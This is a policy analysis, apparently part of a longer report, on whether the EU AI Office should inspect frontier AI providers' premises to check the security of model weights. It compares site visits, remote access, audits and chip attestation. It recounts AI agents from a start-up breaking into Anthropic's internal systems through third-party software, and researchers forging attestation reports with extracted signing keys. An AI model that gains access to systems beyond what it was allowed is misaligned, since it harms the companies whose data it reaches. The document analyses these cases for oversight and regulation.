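With both documents and remote access, the provider decides what officials see, because it selects the files and the machines to connect. It may leave something out by mistake, such as a forgotten backup made two years ago. RAND points out that one extra, poorly protected copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security, so the forgotten machine may be the one that matters most. Officials in the building can ask about a rack the provider didn't mention, but they still depend on the provider to tell them about other buildings.

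Officials also lose surprise, because a decision requesting access to a model must give the provider a deadline. This matters little for a wall or a door, because a company can't rebuild a data centre in a week. But an administrator can delete thirty unnecessary accounts in a few minutes. Officials could still detect this from a log of permission changes if the company can't edit the log, and RAND recommends protecting security logs with hardware at level 4. Surprise matters much more at a company without such logs.

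The third loss is unprepared conversation with employees. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking sensitive information, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A colleague might mention such behaviour to an inspector in casual conversation, but it is unlikely to appear in a written reply drafted by the company's lawyers. Some employees would say nothing in front of their managers, so inspectors would need to be able to meet them alone, as ECB inspectors can.

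### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. The agents exploited weaknesses in business software from other suppliers and reached meeting records, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's account, says some of the messages discussed advanced models.

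Cathedral says its agents found the way in in less than 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts could be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful route. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

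Anthropic also says Cathedral did not reach model weights, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible.

An inspection would probably not have found the flaws in the software. They were in other companies' products, and an official watching somebody use one would have seen it working normally. Inspectors checking the security of model weights might not even have looked at the sales and personnel systems.

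Inspectors might have noticed a broader problem. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post and thought it had exposed a lapse in how Anthropic managed outside software suppliers. He thought Anthropic could have done better, although the problem is difficult. RAND's level 3 requires any supplier whose software can reach sensitive material to be as secure as the AI company itself. Inspectors could have asked which outside products were connected to internal systems and who had checked them, but the AI Office could have requested the same information by letter. A visit would have added little unless the reply was incomplete.

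A visit might be more useful now. The public evidence that Cathedral did not reach the weights comes from Anthropic's own statement. Officials could ask to see every connection between the business systems and the machines that hold the weights, and have an engineer show them that an account like the ones Cathedral used can't cross from one to the other. They could also do much of this remotely, if Anthropic connected the right systems.

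### A recorder behind a television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI concluded it had been there since about 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises a statement from US prosecutors.

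The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that the engineer planted the device, had no authority to enter the room, and later left a second recorder in a bag elsewhere in the building. Bot Mutiny notes that the engineer is presumed innocent and that the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

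An inspection would almost certainly have missed the recorder. If officials had spent one randomly chosen five-day week a year at the office, their visit would have had only about a 2% chance of overlapping with the two days before OpenAI found it. They would also have had to look behind the right television. Even the monthly search for devices that RAND recommends for data centres would usually have come too late. OpenAI's staff had a much better chance of finding the recorder because they were there every day.

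The recorder exposed a weakness that lasted longer than the recorder did. According to the complaint, the room had no camera when somebody installed the recorder, though cameras elsewhere showed the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September. A visitor could have noticed the missing camera within a minute and asked who could open the door. An official in Brussels could have found the same gap from a plan of the cameras, but only by knowing to ask for one.

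Executives discuss secrets in the conference room, but inspectors looking for risks to model weights might reasonably have ignored it because no weights are stored there. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of the methods that improve AI systems can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The AI Act's duty to secure the model and its physical infrastructure probably does not cover such conversations, so an inspector might have no right to examine the room.

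### The case for staying in Brussels

An ordinary inspection would not have been the best way to find the weakness in either case. A tour of a data centre may show officials little more than rows of locked cabinets. If the Commission obtained the employee-level access that Regulation 2026/1755 allows it to request, a specialist in Brussels could examine the systems directly. The specialist could run thousands of checks in the time it takes to fly to Oregon, and repeat them the following week to see what had changed.

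What inspectors find on a visit also goes out of date as soon as somebody installs a new machine, whereas remote checks could eventually be continuous. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to send outsiders cryptographic proof of which software they are running. But they note that today's commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. Someone who has tampered with the hardware might therefore be able to defeat such a system, so somebody still has to inspect the machines in person, at least occasionally.

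An on-site inspector needs to know what to look for. At security level 4, RAND expects a company's own security team to have about 100 people, at least ten of them with practical experience of state attackers. The AI Office's whole evaluation unit is far smaller, and few of its members are likely to have that background. Some tampering is also invisible without equipment, and Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays and electrical tests for critical components. A generalist would learn more by watching the company's specialists do their regular inspection than by examining the racks without them.

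Every visitor is also a security risk. An inspector might be working for a foreign intelligence service or leave a notebook on a train. RAND's level 4 forbids third parties any access to the weights or the protected equipment, so a company following it literally would have to turn officials away. Thiergart and colleagues would admit visitors to secure areas if a fully vetted employee accompanied them at all times, the company logged everything they did, and nobody brought in a wireless device.

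Remote access also carries risks, and they may be larger than those of a visit. An escorted visitor taking notes by hand can't carry away two terabytes of data, but an intruder who took over an official's remote account might have employee-level access for weeks. Visitors pose a more plausible risk in offices, where they could overhear a conversation or read a screen, and through the notes they take home about the company's defences.

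At level 5, the provider's home government might also have a say in who gets in. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that companies can't reach that level without government help, including counter-intelligence support. It also predicts that any lasting international arrangement for verifying AI security will need direct dealings between governments. An agency that had helped protect an American data centre would probably want to vet any European who entered it.

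### What remote checks still can't replace

Officials could have an unprepared conversation with an engineer by video, without entering the building, if the law let them choose whom to question. Article 91 of the AI Act does not give them that right. It would give them most of what they lose by not questioning people on site, although someone could still sit beside the engineer out of view of the camera, and officials would not meet other staff, such as a night guard, by chance.

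Reliable logs could remove much of the need for surprise inspections. If a company can't alter the record of its permissions, officials will see which ones it changed before they arrived. The logs won't show whether physical objects were removed, because a technician who takes an unlisted drive from a cupboard leaves no trace in the permission system.

The provider's control over what officials see is harder to overcome. More remote access lets officials examine known machines more closely, but it doesn't reveal a machine the provider has left out. This is a strong reason to visit in person, even briefly and without highly specialised inspectors, because officials with a list of serial numbers may be able to find an extra server just by walking along the racks.

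Better security would make remote inspection even harder. Under RAND's security level 5, the isolated network has outside connections only for uses essential to production, and any other work with the weights has to be done in the building. An official who asked for the same access as an employee would have to go there too.

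## What could replace a right of entry?

The AI Office cannot enter a model provider's premises, but a provider can let other people in, and some technical checks can be done without a visit. The usefulness of these substitutes depends on who chooses the checker, whether the Office can compel the check, whether the check can cover premises in the United States, and how much of the result the Office sees.

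| Substitute | Who chooses the checker | Can the AI Office compel it? | Does it reach US premises? | What the AI Office sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security review under the Code of Practice | The provider | No | Yes | The review, if there is one | Promised by signatories, with exceptions |
| Outside audit | Usually the provider | No | Yes | What the provider passes on, unless the law requires more | Early pilots of the lowest level |
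| Agreed visit | Open to negotiation | Only once a commitment is binding | Yes, unless the US government objects | What the agreement covers | On paper |
| Check by a US or UK institute | The institute, if the provider agrees | No | A US institute could go there | What the institute may share | Tests of models, not premises |
| Hardware attestation | In effect, the chip maker | Unclear | Yes, electronically | Which software the enrolled chips run | In commercial use, but not for the AI Office |

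### Security reviews under the Code

Signatories of the Code of Practice promise an independent security review only where their own expertise falls short, so a company with a large security team could decide that it never needs one. Summaries can make this commitment sound firmer than it is. For example, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists regular independent external reviews among the Code's requirements.

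If a provider commissions a review, it picks the firm, agrees the scope and pays. The reviewers can visit a data centre in Indiana without diplomatic difficulty, because no foreign official is involved. The AI Office receives the review along with the provider's own account of its security, but it cannot choose what the reviewers look at.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code leaves too many such decisions to providers, and proposes that the AI Office list the points at which a provider has to make a judgement and that each provider explain its choice at every point. The article's examples concern model testing, but the list could also cover the decision to do without an outside security review. The Office could then see which companies had skipped the review and ask why. This would help the Office choose its questions, though it would still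 depend on the providers' answers.

### Audits with graded assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies, including how they protect model weights. It defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors take on trust. The level would determine how thoroughly they check, for example, a company's claim that only twelve people can export the weights.

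At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one AI system and accept most of the company's statements, so they would probably just record the number twelve. At level 2, they interview staff in several departments and compare written policies with what people do. They could find a basic failure of access control, but only in the areas they sampled. They also assume the company is not trying to deceive them. At level 3, they stay for years and may examine any system and interview any relevant employee.

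Only level 4 includes unannounced inspections of buildings. Several independently selected teams assume that the company might cheat. They take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal a theft or undeclared computing power.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable, so the audit that comes closest to a dawn raid is still only a proposal. As an example of an early audit, they cited a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The review did not test the physical security of a data centre. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 possibly in late 2027, the last two only if significant investment began soon.

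Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do most of the auditing under public supervision, because governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists. That would suit an AI Office with 36 people in its evaluation unit. But an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason not to upset the client. They cite the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company. Its auditors had approved its accounts for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. They propose that someone other than the audited company pay for audits from level 3 upwards.

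The AI Office cannot order an audit of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports that some people read the Act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors, but Article 55 requires adequate security and does not specify who must check it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them.

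According to Martino Lena, Anthropic has gone further and committed to having evaluators from outside organisations work inside the company. They could be the nearest thing to a resident inspector in the United States. Unlike visitors, they would learn how the company works on ordinary days, but the company would decide whether they examine the security of model weights and what they may tell EU regulators.

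The AI Office might want to appoint such people as its own experts, since they would already know the systems. The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 makes that harder, because it requires the Commission to take account of any contract between an expert and a provider in at least the previous 12 months.

### Visits by agreement

A provider could invite the AI Office to see a data centre, though there appears to be no public example of this. On an informal visit, the provider would choose the day and the route and could end the tour at any time, so officials would see little that it did not want to show them.

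A commitment under Article 93(3), which the Commission can make binding, would be firmer. The provision covers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, and a visit alone does not mitigate one. But the provider might promise to encrypt every copy of its weights and to admit inspectors twice a year to check that it has. The visits would then be part of a measure that reduces the risk.

Competition law offers some support for accepting such a promise even though the Act contains no right of entry. In *Alrosa* (2010), the Court of Justice held that companies offering commitments may knowingly concede more than the Commission could impose on them. The judgment concerned Regulation 1/2003, but Christoph points out that Article 93(3) of the Act follows the same model.

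Another competition case shows why the inspections would matter. In 2009, Microsoft made a binding commitment to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers, and the Commission relied on the company to monitor its own compliance. The choice screen was missing from a version of Windows from May 2011 to July 2012, so about 15 million users did not see it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. Millions of customers could have noticed the missing screen, but an unencrypted backup in Oregon could go unnoticed for years.

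The Commission might also find it harder to punish broken commitments under the AI Act than under competition law. Regulation 1/2003 expressly allows fines for breaching a commitment. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions commitments only as a factor in setting a fine. If a provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the closed proceedings under Regulation 2026/1755, but it may then have to prove the original infringement.

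The agreement could specify who makes the visits. In competition and merger cases, a company often proposes and pays an independent trustee, who needs the Commission's approval and reports to it. An AI provider could propose an American security firm as its trustee. The firm's staff could enter the Oregon site as the company's guests, and the US government might object less to them than to officials from Brussels. The government could still restrict what the firm sends to the Commission.

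### Tests by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that a few companies have given government institutes deeper access than most evaluators get, including internal documents and the models' written reasoning.

Companies can also refuse access. Martino Lena recounts that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic announced its commitment to embedded evaluators. Neither decision required a regulator's approval. If the AI Office had relied on the UK institute's tests, it would have had no pre-release tests of that model.

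CAISI's one advantage over every European body is that its staff could visit an American data centre without entering a foreign country. But CAISI tests models rather than inspecting buildings, and it may not be a stable partner. Euronews' *Washington AI-biztonság felügyeletével foglalkozó kormányzati szerve vezető nélkül maradt* (2026) reports that in November 2026 CAISI had no head and was moving closer to the White House. The EU would also be relying on an agency whose government opposes much of the EU's digital enforcement.

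The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea already belong to an international network that develops shared methods for evaluating AI, as Christoph notes. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for countries to work together on testing the most advanced models, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Shared methods would make it easier for the AI Office to use another institute's results, but would not oblige anyone to hand them over.

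Confidentiality is another obstacle. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but a provider might object that neither institute is a regulator. An institute that passed on a provider's secrets without permission would also risk losing access to its next model. The simplest solution would be for the provider to consent, in its contract with the institute, to sharing the findings with the AI Office.

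### Proof from the hardware

In remote attestation, a chip reports what software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single line. The chip then signs the fingerprint with its key. Someone in Brussels could verify the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

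A provider can use the same mechanism to protect its weights by encrypting them and releasing the decryption key only to chips that report the right fingerprint. A thief who steals a drive or starts the server with different software cannot decrypt the weights.

Companies already sell and use this technology. Nvidia has offered it on data-centre chips since its H100 generation. Since 2024, Apple has used attestation for some of its AI services, so that an iPhone sends a request only to servers that prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. No model provider is known to send attestation reports to the AI Office.

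The AI Office could receive the reports as easily from Oregon as from Frankfurt, and the provider's staff cannot normally alter them. But the AI Office would have to trust the chip maker, which issues the keys, and the reports would cover only the chips the provider had enrolled. They would not show a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server. They also would not show who can approve a new version of the software, and one of those people could approve a version that exports the weights.

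Signing keys can leak. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel processors and could then forge attestation reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a provider that relies on attestation still needs somebody to guard the server room.

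The AI Office probably could not require attestation. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows access to a model through "further appropriate technical means", which might cover reports that a provider's chips already produce. Those words would be much harder to read as a power to make the provider buy different chips.

### What the Commission can bargain with

A provider might agree to visits or attestation because the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

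Suppose an evaluation finds that a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and the provider's written answers about its security contradict each other. Someone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards, so the Commission might have the "serious and substantiated concern" it needs to request mitigation or restrict the model. The provider could offer to admit a trustee to its data centres instead, because a few visits a year would cost it far less than losing its European customers.

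The threat is weaker if the only problem is poor security, because a restriction would not make the weights any safer. It has no force for a model that the company does not sell in the EU. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not comment when journalists asked in September which versions were available in the EU.

Interim measures also have limits. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), a response to the Commission's 2026 consultation written for the Future of Life Institute, asked the Commission to confirm that it could use them against models already on the market and after formal proceedings had begun. The final regulation confirms neither. Read literally, it lets the Commission order interim measures only before it opens proceedings, so the Commission would lose that option against OpenAI and Anthropic if it opened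 the cases it was reportedly preparing in December. It could still request a restriction under Article 93.

A provider could also raise legal objections to the bargain. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a court is unlikely to let the Commission withdraw a chatbot used by millions of people because its provider refused to show officials a server room. The provider could also argue that the Act does not expressly provide for visits to model providers, and that the Commission was using a threat to obtain a power the legislators had not granted. *Alrosa* would help the Commission if the company had offered the visits to resolve a genuine concern, but much less if officials had demanded them from the start.

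The Commission might hesitate to carry out its threat. European companies that had no part in the security failure would have to replace the model in their products, perhaps with a worse one. The US government might retaliate with tariffs. A provider that expected the Commission to back down would have little reason to let anyone in.

Delaying a new model would be a more credible threat than withdrawing an established one, because no European business depends on the new model yet. The Commission could also offer an incentive by asking fewer questions of providers that accept regular visits. According to Christoph, it has already said that it will place more trust in signatories of the Code and send more information requests to other companies. The incentive would be modest, but it would not threaten anyone's access to a model.

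### Who wants to change the Act?

The Hungarian government has come closest to asking for officials inside AI companies. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, the team would take part in developing and testing the most advanced models, assess their risks, and slow or stop the development of those it considered too dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made similar proposals, but that voluntary promises by companies were not enough.

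The proposal is broader than a power to inspect premises. A team that follows a model's development would see much of how the company works, but its main job would be to judge whether the model is dangerous, not who can copy it. A right of entry would also not be enough to let EU experts stop a training run. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the legislators would first have to narrow that exemption.

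Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to use its existing powers more actively. He complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). An inspection power would not have solved that problem, because officials have to know about an incident before they can inspect the site.

The 2026 consultation produced no prominent call for inspections either. The Commission asked for views on how it should evaluate models, select experts and conduct fining proceedings, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Future of Life Institute, which usually favours stricter rules, made seven recommendations, none of which concerned entry to premises. It asked for longer evaluations, published summary findings, protection for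 complainants, and access to versions of a model without its safeguards.

Its most detailed recommendation was about the independence of outside experts. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, Uuk wanted the Commission to accept people with recent ties to AI companies until August 2028 and apply stricter rules afterwards. Uuk also wanted experts to have to wait 12 months after an appointment before working for a provider. The final regulation requires a declaration of interests, which the institute had requested, but contains neither the transition nor the waiting period.

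This silence on inspections is only weak evidence that nobody wants them. The consultation concerned an implementing regulation, which can only fill in the details of powers already in the Act, so it was the wrong place to request a new power of entry. There is also no clear list of opponents, because there appears to be no formal proposal to inspect model providers for companies and governments to oppose. Some of the member states that questioned the inspection rules for AI systems in early 2026 would probably raise similar doubts about models.

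### The review clause and the limits of an amendment

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028. The evaluation must consider whether the Office has enough powers and resources, and whether to strengthen its enforcement role. A review of the whole Act, including the structure of enforcement, is due a year later. The Commission could recommend inspections of model providers in either report, but a power to carry them out would require an amendment to the Act. Only the Commission can propose that amendment, and Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it.

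The Commission can propose an amendment at any time, without waiting for the review. It did so with the Digital Omnibus, which took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission waited until August 2028 and the legislators were equally quick, the new power would enter into force around April 2029. They might well be slower, because in 2026 an approaching deadline pressed them to agree.

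The drafting would be fairly easy. The legislators could extend the tasks in Article 75a to cover the duties of model providers, and the existing rules on seals, judges and police assistance would then apply. They would have to add a penalty for refusing entry, since Article 101 does not mention premises. They could also add the rules on periodic penalty payments that Uuk found missing, so that a company could not keep inspectors out by paying a single fine.

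Officials could then visit the provider's offices in Dublin and question the engineers there about the security of the weights. If the amendment also covered suppliers' premises, they could enter a rented data centre in Frankfurt. They could not enter one in Texas unless the United States agreed, even if the Act clearly authorised it. The EU could make a provider's consent to foreign visits a condition of selling its model, as it does for some clearing houses, but the provider cannot consent on behalf of its government.
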